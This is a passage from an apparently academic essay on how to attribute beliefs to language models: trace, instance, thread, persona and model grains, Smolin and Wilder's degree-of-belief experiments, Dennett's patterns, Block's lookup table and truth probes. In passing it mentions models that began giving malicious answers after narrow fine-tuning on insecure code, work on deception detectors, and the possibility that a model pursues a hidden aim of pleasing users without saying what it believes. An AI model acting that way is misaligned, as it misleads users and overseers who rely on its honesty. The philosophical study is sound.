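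With a person, we would normally include forced answers, because what someone would say if interrupted is good evidence of what they think, even if nobody interrupts. But the model's forced answers come from other contexts, so they are strictly outside the grain of this one trace. The instruction to answer immediately may also change what it is supposed to measure. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had much less effect on a model's decisions than sentences the model produced itself in that context. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the abrupt interruption is why forced answers did worse than probes in R1's smaller relatives. An interpreter who wants to stay closer to natural behaviour could continue the trace from token 400 many times without adding anything, though those continuations would also be other branches.

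The words still deserve some weight, because they often help predict what a model will do in other cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 36.5%, and the result held for reasoning traces as well as for explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when those models were stronger.

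But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it avoids taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

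## Belief of the model across contexts, compared with belief in one trace

GPT-5.2 gave its two verdicts about the car in separate contexts, and each looks reasonable on its own. They conflict only if the same believer gave both. Anyone who attributes a belief to a model across several traces has to decide which traces to treat as coming from the same believer.

### Candidates for a wider believer

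The widest candidate for what holds a belief is the model, meaning one set of weights wherever it runs. Chalmers, who speaks of "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether they are real beliefs, rejects this candidate. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he does so because the weights are an abstract object that needn't be running anywhere, don't change during a conversation, and produce very different behaviour in different contexts.

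The last reason matters most to an interpretationist. Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree with it in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Goldstein and Lederman look for whatever we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than we need to, and they choose instances. An instance generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, because its training reinforced those aims, and it also wants whatever the prompt tells it to pursue.

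Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation may move between data centres, and one chip serves many conversations. An instance avoids both problems because it stays the same whichever machine runs it. But an instance does not last through a change of model, and some services change models partway through a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a reasoning model. The thread that Chalmers prefers continues through the change because it is a series of instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before.

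When the model changes, attributing beliefs to instances leads to different predictions from attributing them to threads. Suppose a service switches models after the words "His hunger" in the couplet about the rabbit. The second model receives only the text, not the first model's features for "rabbit", and may well end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin take this to show that a new mind has taken over. The example counts less against attributing beliefs to the thread when the text records them. If the user has said that their sister is a vet, the second model can read that as easily as the first, so someone who attributes the belief to the thread will still predict correctly.

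Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. They use "persona" to mean a stable, recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is one persona. Another appeared when researchers trained models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the models began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

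Most of the evidence that personas have some structure inside the network comes from work by Lu and colleagues, which Beckmann and Butlin describe. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. A few independent directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles: 4 in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles similar to the trained assistant to fantastical ones. In one conversation, a user kept asking Qwen to attend to its own experience. Qwen's activations drifted away from the assistant end as it began to describe itself as conscious.

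Beckmann and Butlin then edited the activations that Qwen had stored for its earlier replies in that conversation, moving them about 15% towards the assistant without changing the text. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. Every time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one called itself a language model. This suggests that later replies draw on the persona stored with earlier ones, though the experiment covered only one model and one conversation.

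On Beckmann and Butlin's instance-persona view, a believer is the part of an instance during which one persona is active. On their model-persona view, a believer is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona's behaviour, so the same believer can be active in thousands of conversations at once. The second view needs personas to have fairly sharp boundaries, because otherwise nobody could say that the same persona had returned. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the evidence for such boundaries is still partial.

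They argue that personas would predict behaviour better than Goldstein and Lederman's general aims, because those aims give no reason to expect a helpful assistant to turn into a ghost. That is plausible for conversations where this happens, but they don't measure how much better the predictions would be or how often a persona changes in ordinary use.

The last candidate is the character that Keeling and Street propose. They contrast it with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who separately tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from its supposed beliefs would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing they could check their predictions against. A chatbot's character replies, so both observers can test their predictions and revise them. Some characters are still too simple to count. If a user writes "You are a pirate" and the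 model produces stock pirate phrases, the instruction alone explains the reply about as well as any beliefs would.

The candidates differ over when one believer ends and another begins:

| Candidate | New conversation with the same model | Another model takes over | Persona changes partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | New | Same |
| Instance | New | New | Same |
| Thread | New | Same | Same |
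| Instance-persona | New | New | New |
| Model-persona | Same if the persona is the same | New | New |
| Character | New | Usually the same | Same if the change is gradual |

Only the model and the model-persona can hold a belief across separate conversations. The other four are limited to one conversation, though they may span more than one trace, because a conversation can contain many traces.

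### Beliefs that change with the prompt

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the strongest case against the two wider candidates. It argues that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals do. In one test, a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini rarely gave up this identity under ordinary questioning, although convincing evidence against it could make it do so. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When other prompts gave Gemini an elaborate fictional role, it nearly always dropped the role once told to stop role-playing and describe itself.

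So acting a part seems to differ from believing the prompt, but the prompt did change what Gemini treated as true. An experimenter who established in one context that Gemini believed it was Gemini couldn't assume the same in the next.

Such a change can be a coherent response to evidence. A traveller who hears that the train is cancelled changes their mind, and two travellers may believe different things because they heard different announcements. The system prompt may have been evidence in the same way. When the researchers asked four models how realistic various prompts were, all four judged the ones about Qwen far more realistic than the fictional ones.

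This explanation works well for instances, since each has its own evidence. It works less well for the view that there is one believer in all conversations. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who give the same persona conflicting but credible reports of a recent event. If the persona is a single mind, it now believes both that the event happened and that it didn't. They reply that people hold conflicting beliefs at different times because they have had different experiences, and that a mind with many separate branches might hold them in different branches for the same reason.

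In the remaining cases, no new evidence has arrived. For example, swapping the men and the women gave GPT-5.2 no reason to abandon its rule against active measures. Similarly, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, argue that models act in ways that don't fit their stated beliefs.

One reply is that beliefs can be fragmented. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, discusses people who have information available for some purposes but not for others. Someone may turn a tap correctly every morning but be unable to say which way it turns. People can also hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, identified individuals who did so in two experiments with 500 and 274 participants. A person might agree that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair, but deny that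 whales have any. We don't usually conclude that such a person has no beliefs about whales.

If an interpreter may add a new fragment whenever a model contradicts itself, no behaviour could count against the claim that the model has beliefs. Judging interpretations by their description length guards against this, because each added fragment makes the description longer.

Suppose a model is asked "Are you Gemini?" in 1,000 contexts and answers yes in 900 and no in 100. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. The description "It believes it is Gemini" leaves 100 exceptions, which take about 469 bits to list. If the exceptions are exactly the contexts in which the prompt names another model, the interpreter can replace that list with the rule "unless the prompt names another model", which takes perhaps 100 bits. Two fragments with a short rule for switching between them then describe the answers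 better than one belief does. But a fragmented believer passes Dennett's test only when the switches are predictable, because naming each context and giving it its own fragment takes more bits than listing the answers.

### Sixteen answers from one degree of belief

Contradictory answers may also be noise. People who think rain is 60% likely don't always take an umbrella, and they may give two different numbers if asked twice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a model's answers to differently worded prompts scatter around a single degree of belief.

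They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

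The model received 16 separate prompts for every case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, the model might read that it should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or that a bet wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. Anyone who wants only the best average result should say yes to all three versions if the probability is above 20% and no if it is below. The other three problems had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

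Each prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so the 16 answers to a case came from 16 different traces. Smolin and Wilder were therefore looking for a belief that the model holds across contexts.

They gave each case a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the answer to the unknown is yes. They assumed that once $z$ is fixed, the 16 answers are independent of each other, so that $z$ has to account for everything the answers have in common. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they set

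$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{P(\text{no}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

For each prompt, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case in a domain. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, which is the monotonicity constraint. If a model's threshold for screening is 10% and $\beta_j$ is 2, it recommends screening 18% of the time when $z$ is 5%, half the time when $z$ is 10%, and 84% of the time when $z$ is 20%. A larger $\beta_j$ makes this rate rise more steeply around the threshold. For the numerical report, the average answer had to equal $z$, which puts $z$ on the ordinary probability scale.

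Without such constraints, the test would be worthless. A number can have as many digits as we like, so $z$ could encode the 13 decisions, one digit each. It would then "predict" them all without being a degree of belief in anything, like the table used to read chess moves into a cooling stone.

The 12 matched decisions have $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible patterns of yes and no. A model that followed every instruction exactly and had one degree of belief could produce only five of them, depending on whether its belief was below 5%, between two neighbouring thresholds, or at least 33.3%. Identifying one of five patterns takes about 2.3 bits, compared with 12 for listing the decisions. Real models are noisier, so describing their decisions by a degree of belief saves fewer bits.

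Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on most of the cases and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. On each test case, they estimated $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance and $R^2$. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions accounted for.

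For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and $R^2$ was between 60% and 90%. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and weaker models did much worse. Their decisions still tended to follow $z$, but loosely, whereas strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite threshold.

Two further checks support the simple description. Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and replacing the formula with a more flexible rising curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, so the extra bits needed to describe it would have been wasted. They also checked whether a model's decisions contained information about the truth that $z$ had missed. If a model that seemed 20% sure said yes more often when the patient was ill, something other than the inferred belief would be guiding it. The decisions of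 the most capable models contained very little of this extra information.

An interpreter often doesn't need all 16 answers. For the best models, the single numerical report achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the other answers combined, measured as concordance above chance. For weak models, it predicted considerably less well.

### Predicting unfamiliar decisions

In those tests, the interpreter had already seen how the model responded to each of the 16 prompts in other cases. An interpreter who really knows what a model believes ought to be able to predict its response to a new kind of question. Smolin and Wilder therefore replaced the separate constants for each prompt with a shared rule,

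$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{P(\text{no}_j)} = \alpha + \beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right],$$

where $\tau_j$ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They fitted the rule on two of the three ways of presenting a decision and tested it on the third, so that it might have to predict bets without having seen any. They also fitted it on two domains and tested it on the third, and finally did both at once.

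For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate in all these tests, with concordance close to 1 and $R^2$ roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than when the interpreter had examples of the same kind of decision. The accuracy for the most capable models is better evidence of a projectable pattern than the first result, because an interpreter can't learn the quirks of a prompt they have never seen.

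The weaker models' failures also show that a model can have consistent beliefs without using the same threshold for every kind of decision. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. If a model refuses such bets in a regular way, an interpreter can learn its threshold for betting and still predict its decisions from one degree of belief. Someone who saw only that the model gave an event a 60% chance and then refused a favourable bet on it might conclude that it had no settled belief. In the strongest models, this difference between bets and other decisions had largely disappeared.

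These results weaken the objection from context, but the contexts were mild. The prompts changed the question but not the evidence, and none told the model that it was somebody else. Every unknown had only two possible answers, and every decision was a single imaginary choice with no later consequences. The models also only said what they would do, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that it is hard to tell acting on a belief from asserting one in a system that only converses. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which they couldn't read one or more of the 16 answers. This hardly affected most models but removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

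### Branches of the same case

A model can have one average degree of belief about each patient and still reach different views in different traces. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they asked the model to reason about how likely the unknown was, without asking for a number, and sampled five traces. They then returned to the end of each trace and asked for a probability five separate times. This gave 750 responses (30 × 5 × 5) for each model in each domain. The design builds on the resampling in *Thought Branches*.

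If the reasoning made no difference, answers from the same branch would be no more alike than answers from different branches. To measure how alike they were, Smolin and Wilder calculated the intraclass correlation,

$$r = \frac{\text{variance between branches}}{\text{variance between branches} + \text{variance within branches}},$$

for each case and averaged it. It was typically about 0.5. So about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it had already written.

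This helps with the invented case, where 14 of the 20 fresh runs ended in C. That split could have reflected one uncertain belief or a mixture of settled ones, and distinguishing these requires several answers from partway through each run. If every run gave C about 70% of the time, $r$ would be close to zero, and the differences between runs would be noise around a single belief. If 14 runs always gave C and six always gave B, $r$ would be 1, and each run would have a settled belief. A value of 0.5 means that the runs favor different answers, but that answers also vary within each run.

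The figure's importance is easy to overestimate because it leaves out differences between cases. Suppose a model's reports have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across patients and about 6 points across repeated assessments of the same patient. The variances are 400 and 36, and half of 36 is 18, about 4% of the total. With numbers like these, an interpreter would learn far more from knowing which patient the model was assessing than from knowing which branch it was on.

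In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder compared how well the two grains supported prediction. They sampled 20 branches of reasoning for each case and collected all 16 answers from each branch. They again predicted the decisions from the likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions, using evidence first from the same branch and then from another branch of the same case. Evidence from another branch usually predicted the answers with some success, but evidence from the same branch generally did better, sometimes by a wide margin.

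Both grains therefore capture real patterns in these data. The model has a view of each case that persists across branches, and each branch adds its own leaning. Smolin and Wilder expected this kind of mixed result, because every instance shares what the weights learned in training, and reasoning would be pointless if it never changed anything.

The evidence here is more limited than for the main result. The experiment branched only two models, and neither was among the strongest tested. A more consistent model might show less variation between branches, or might depend more on its reasoning. The models reasoned in reply to a prompt that asked them to, and this reasoning may differ from the trace a reasoning model writes by default. The prompt for a probability also told the model to reason again before giving the number, so some of the variation within a branch must come from this further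 reasoning. Stopping later would probably have given a higher correlation. The experiment also didn't vary the persona, although the same method could measure how much answers depend on it.

### What the finer grain saves

We can convert the correlation into bits if we assume that the reports follow a normal distribution. The result is only an illustration, since real reports can't go below 0 or above 1 and tend to be round numbers.

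Suppose two interpreters encode $m$ reports from one branch, and both know the average and the spread of the model's reports on that case. The first treats every report as a fresh draw from the model. The second also uses the earlier reports from the branch to work out which way it leans. On average, the second interpreter saves

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left[(1-r)^{m-1}\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr)\right]$$

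bits.

With $r = 0.5$, the first report saves nothing because there is no earlier report to predict it from. Knowing the first report reduces the variance of the second by $r^2$, or 25%, which saves $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.75}$, or about 0.21 bits. The third saves about 0.29 bits. The saving per report rises towards half a bit but never reaches it, because half of the variance would remain even if we knew exactly how the branch leans.

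| Reports from the branch | Bits saved, $r = 0.2$ | Bits saved, $r = 0.5$ | Bits saved, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 13.7 | 46.7 | 111.8 |

A saving of 1.2 bits on five reports from a single branch is less than the number of bits needed to write "this branch leans towards yes". But the rule for using earlier reports needs stating only once. The first branching experiment had 150 branches for each model in each domain, so at 1.2 bits per branch the total saving is about 180 bits.

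Someone who knew the branch's leaning from the start would save half a bit on every report, or 10 bits on 20 reports. The second interpreter has to learn the leaning and saves 7.8 bits, about 2.2 fewer. Reading the trace might provide some of that information in advance, which could save bits even on the first report. How much it provides depends on how well the trace's words match the answers, and this varied a great deal in the experiments on single traces.

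Using the finer grain in the wrong place makes predictions worse. Suppose an interpreter knows exactly how one branch leans and takes this for the model's view in general. With $r = 0.5$, they would lose about 0.9 bits on each report from any other branch, compared with someone who used only the average for the case. A conversation in which a model's own reasoning has led it to an unusual opinion is therefore a bad guide to the same model's answers to other users.

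The finer grain is therefore useful roughly in proportion to how much behaviour from the same trace an interpreter wants to predict. A clinic that asks a model one question about each patient, each in a new context, gains little from knowing how the model leans in particular branches. A doctor who asks the model 20 more questions after it has reasoned about one patient would benefit from tracking what it has come to believe in that conversation.

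## Whether successful prediction is enough for belief

A doctor who keeps track of what a model has "come to believe" about a patient will predict its next answers better than one who doesn't. That leaves open whether the model really believes anything. Interpretationists think that prediction settles this too. Applied to the choice of grain, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a system believes is whatever the best intentional description of its behaviour ascribes to it.
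2. The best description is the one that predicts and compresses the behaviour best.
3. So the grain at which a description does this fixes what the model believes.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Totals in bits are comparable only when they are for the same data, and each grain uses different data. In the invented case, counting the forced answers changed which interpretation did best. We therefore have to decide which behaviour matters before we can use the argument to choose a grain. Most critics, though, reject the premises, especially the one about what belief is.

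### Thermostats and robot vacuums

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees, so we could say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects that interpretationism attributes mental states too freely in this way. On that view, a robot vacuum "wants" to clean the flat, and the chess computer Deep Blue "knows" how to play chess, although it may only be processing data about states of the board. These descriptions are coherent, but DeVita thinks they may still be false.

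The premise about belief does need to be stricter. Some intentional description of a thermostat will always be better than the others, even if all of them are poor. Interpretationists need one that is also better than any description that doesn't mention beliefs, and no intentional description of a thermostat meets that standard, because "heating on below 20 degrees" predicts just as much in fewer words.

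A robot vacuum that turns whenever it bumps into something is much the same. But suppose it keeps a map, and someone moves its charger while it is cleaning. If we assume it believes the charger is still in the old spot, we can predict that it will drive there first. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel imagines someone moving the pills that a nursing robot has to fetch. The robot rolls to the wrong drawer, announces that the pills are supposed to be there, and starts a search. We can predict all of this by attributing to the robot the false belief that the pills are still in that drawer.

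So the pattern comes in degrees, depending on how wide a range of behaviour a belief helps to predict. Deep Blue would have a few beliefs, all about chess. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions chess computers as an awkward case for a view as permissive as Dennett's. The case seems tolerable, since processing data about the board doesn't rule out having beliefs about it, just as updating cells didn't rule out beliefs for the chess player in the Game of Life.

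Anyone who still finds "belief" too strong can use Chalmers's more cautious term, "quasi-belief". As DeVita explains it, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour in terms of the belief. DeVita finds such explanations hollow because they are psychological in name only and could miss rich inner states unlike ours. DeVita prefers "cognitive graphs", which link a query, a store of information and an output. For states that resemble belief, the graph adds a certainty between 0 and 1. But to predict anything else from that certainty, an interpreter has to say how it affects other answers, which makes it look a lot like a degree of belief.

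Schwitzgebel thinks full belief involves conscious experience, such as feeling surprised to be wrong. Since people may never agree whether AI systems are conscious, Schwitzgebel proposes "belief\*", which leaves experience out. To have a belief\* that P, a language model has to state P when someone asks, and often when P matters to something else it is writing. It should rarely deny P or claim not to know. It has to draw the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs\*, and these patterns have to stay fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.

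In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, worked out that the atomic number must be 27, called element 27 iron, then listed element 27 as cobalt and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Someone interpreting only that reply could say that the model believed the answer was iron and then corrected itself. Schwitzgebel denies that it had a belief\* either way, partly because its answers also varied from one attempt to the next. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the disagreement over how to interpret such a reply would arise for any model. Cautious terms such as "quasi-belief" don't resolve it, because we would still have to ask whether the quasi-belief at token 400 was B or C.

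### A table with every answer in it

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that behaviour, however complicated, can't be enough for intelligence. Two systems might behave alike whatever anyone said to them, while only one was intelligent. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason, so the other system would presumably have no beliefs.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes Block's example of a machine that stores every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party comes across as a sensible person. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. It does the same at every turn. Block thought that this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the programmers deserved all the credit.

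One reply is that the table is absurdly large. With 100 different characters, there are $10^{1000}$ possible messages of 500 characters, and the machine needs an answer to each, but the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hájek proposed requiring a program of reasonable size, which would have to compress its information about the world.

A limit on the machine's size excludes the lookup table, but it also changes Dennett's test, which concerns how briefly we can describe behaviour, not how much storage the machine uses. A description in terms of belief would compress the table's conversations as well as it compresses a person's. An interpretationist who rejects the table because of its size has added a condition about the mechanism and no longer holds the pure version of the view.

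Another reply is to look for situations in which the table would behave differently from a person. The table has an answer to everything a judge could type in the hour, so different questions won't expose it, but it has no answers after that. McDermott adds that the judges mustn't compare notes, since they might notice that one table governs all the conversations. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, likewise argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not its inner processes.

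Neither difference seems decisive. A short life isn't a lack of intelligence, and a language model at temperature zero also gives two people the same reply to the same text. A more important difference, though again one of mechanism, appears when someone alters the machine. Changing one entry so that the table puts Burundi in the wrong place leaves every other entry as it was, whereas changing an inner state that many answers depend on changes all of them.

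McDermott accepts that a lookup table might be intelligent. Suppose we had a program that modelled a human mind. Automatic rules could in principle rewrite it as a table, replacing calculations with stored results, and McDermott sees no reason why the program should lose its mental states in the process. A critic could reply that the thinking happened when the results were worked out, and that the table only retrieves them.

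Language models, at least, can't be tables of this kind. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of just 20 tokens, while a network with 100 billion weights stores under $10^{13}$ bits. The network therefore has to compress, but this doesn't show that it uses anything like beliefs to do so.

A model could still have memorised many common answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes two experiments in which networks did more than memorise. In one, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, leaving out every game that began with one of the four opening moves. The network did equally well in those games. In the other, a network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. At first it got its training examples right and did badly on new ones, but with much more training it learned a general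 method and dropped what it had memorised. Each network learned only one task, so the experiments are evidence of what training can produce, not of how often a large model relies on memory.

### Bars without a hidden original

Fodor wanted the brain itself to contain a cleaner version of the pattern. On that view, behaviour looks noisy because slips, distractions and observers' mistakes partly hide an orderly process, much as the added noise hid the bars in Dennett's original frames.

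Dennett answered by making bars that had no perfect original. He scattered black dots around five vertical lines, densely near each line and more thinly further away. A simple program then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random on the frame and changed all three dots inside it to the majority colour. If 80% of the dots in a column are black and the colours are independent, the majority is black about 90% of the time. Repeating the process therefore makes mostly black columns blacker and mostly white columns whiter, eventually producing sharp edges that nobody drew.

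A careful observer can tell the frames apart. Bars printed directly almost always have edges at exactly 10, 20, 30 and so on, while voting is more likely to leave an edge one dot away. Dennett thought someone who knew this could still reasonably describe both as bar code.

Dennett and Churchland suspected that beliefs look more definite than the brain processes behind them, which may be graded and complicated, because people express beliefs in separate words. Similarly, a language model that gives B a probability of 0.55 and C a probability of 0.45 will print B every time at temperature zero, so its output doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

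Some readers of a draft took Dennett to mean that beliefs cause nothing. He replied that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" would presumably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take it to mean predicts this better than the colour of its letters.

The voting frames show that order in behaviour doesn't require the same order inside, but they don't show that belief can do without it. Schwitzgebel argues for that separately. In his example, Trina and Jordan both find plaid dungarees hideous, and are alike in everything they would say, do, feel and conclude about them, but have different inner architectures. If we said that Trina "believes" they are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would want a third word for what the two have in common. We would use that word far more often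 than the others, so it might as well be "belief". This is a good argument about which word is useful, but a representationalist could reply that usefulness doesn't settle how to classify things, since biologists stopped calling whales fish however useful the old word was to sailors.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

There are also practical reasons to look inside a network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can pay people to be honest about their beliefs. Suppose someone who announces a probability $x$ gets $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. A person who is 70% sure can expect 79 cents for announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. A language model can't collect the money and may not want it, but researchers can read all of its activations, change them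 and run it again. Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting imaginary bets makes the behavioural evidence look better than it did in 2024, but being able to look inside the model is still valuable.

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an inner state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They judge candidates by accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which is a matter of degree. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain these criteria in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. An accurate state is right where we would expect the model to know the truth. A coherent state respects logic, so if it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false. Uniformity means the same kind of state appears across different subjects, and use means the state typically guides what the model writes.

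Friedman and Duede describe a probe for truth that was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on sentences containing a negation. Later work found two relevant directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in general and one that is sensitive to whether the sentence is negative. Even a probe that handles negation may have learned to detect something other than truth, such as what experts widely believe, because the two would give nearly the same labels.

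Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find it easier than interpretationists to decide whether models have beliefs. They think there is already strong evidence that models represent the world, but that it is still unclear whether these representations guide behaviour steadily enough to be beliefs. For interpretationists, the evidence is mixed. Coding agents break a task into steps, test their work and revise their plans, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But their goals come from a user's prompt, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

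The problem they take most seriously is that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does. They suggest that each session might involve a different agent with its own beliefs. Or the model might have one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. Attributing beliefs to separate sessions avoids the problem by choosing a smaller grain. Attributing a hidden aim to the whole model keeps the larger grain, but the aim should then help us predict the model's answers, for example that they will follow whatever the user seems to want.

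Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can show whether a model has beliefs, because probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. They use "acceptance" in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, which is treating something as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A climber may think an old rope is almost certainly sound but, while packing, accept that it isn't and take another. Like belief, acceptance influences what people do, can apply to many subjects, and has to be fairly consistent. An inner state could therefore meet much of the standard for belief and still be only acceptance.

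Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. We could tell a model a rope's age and test results, then say either that someone will hang washing on it or that someone will climb with it. If the model has a belief about the rope, its estimate of the chance of failure should depend on the age and test results, not on the planned use. Its advice about whether to use the rope is a poor test of belief, because someone with a slight doubt might hang washing on the rope but refuse to climb with it.

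Smolin and Wilder's experiments are some evidence of belief in this sense, since one degree of belief predicted the strongest models' decisions at several different stakes. But their fitted constants could have masked part of any shift in that degree with the stakes. A single trace can't provide this kind of evidence. An interpreter may choose to ascribe a belief to one trace, but has to look at other contexts to find out whether it is a belief or only something the model accepted for the moment.

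### Whose beliefs are they?

Language models learn to write from text by people who had beliefs, so the pattern in a model's output might reflect those people's beliefs rather than the model's. When we hear the boiling point of water in a recorded lecture, we credit the lecturer with the belief, not the recording. We can't tell whose beliefs the pattern reflects from compression alone, because the output is equally compressible either way.

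According to Grzankowski and colleagues, explaining what a model does by its training can make an explanation in terms of beliefs unnecessary only if the two explanations compete and the training one is better. Often they don't compete. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logic problem, so a model might learn to reason by learning to predict text. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the explanations probably do compete when a model reports conscious experiences, because the training text includes people's descriptions of their experiences.

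For beliefs, we can look for cases where the two hypotheses lead to different predictions:

| Test | Only the authors have beliefs | The model has its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Change a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong | It gives the usual answer | It gives the new answer |
| Supply a fact that no author knew and ask what follows | It ignores or merely repeats the fact | It draws the consequences |
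| Ask for an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, then for a flight route | The route may assume a flat Earth | The route fits a round Earth |
| Ask about a claim that many texts repeat and a few careful ones refute | It follows the majority | It can follow the better evidence |

Results from the first test have sometimes favoured the authors. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died in the crash. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

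A model's use of new facts is harder to explain by the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text. If a user mentions that their sister is a vet, and the model later suggests asking her about a sick cat, none of those people need have believed anything about that sister. One could say that the model writes what an author would have written after learning about her. That fits the evidence, but this author is imaginary and has exactly the beliefs that an interpretationist ascribes to the model. The two hypotheses then make the same predictions, and neither depends on what the real authors believed.

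Where the training text is public, researchers could compare the hypotheses by description length. They could predict a model's answers from how often the text asserts each claim, and separately from a list of beliefs inferred from the model's other answers. The better account would encode the model's answers to new questions in fewer bits, including the bits needed to write down any list of beliefs it uses.

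### Can inner structure choose the grain?

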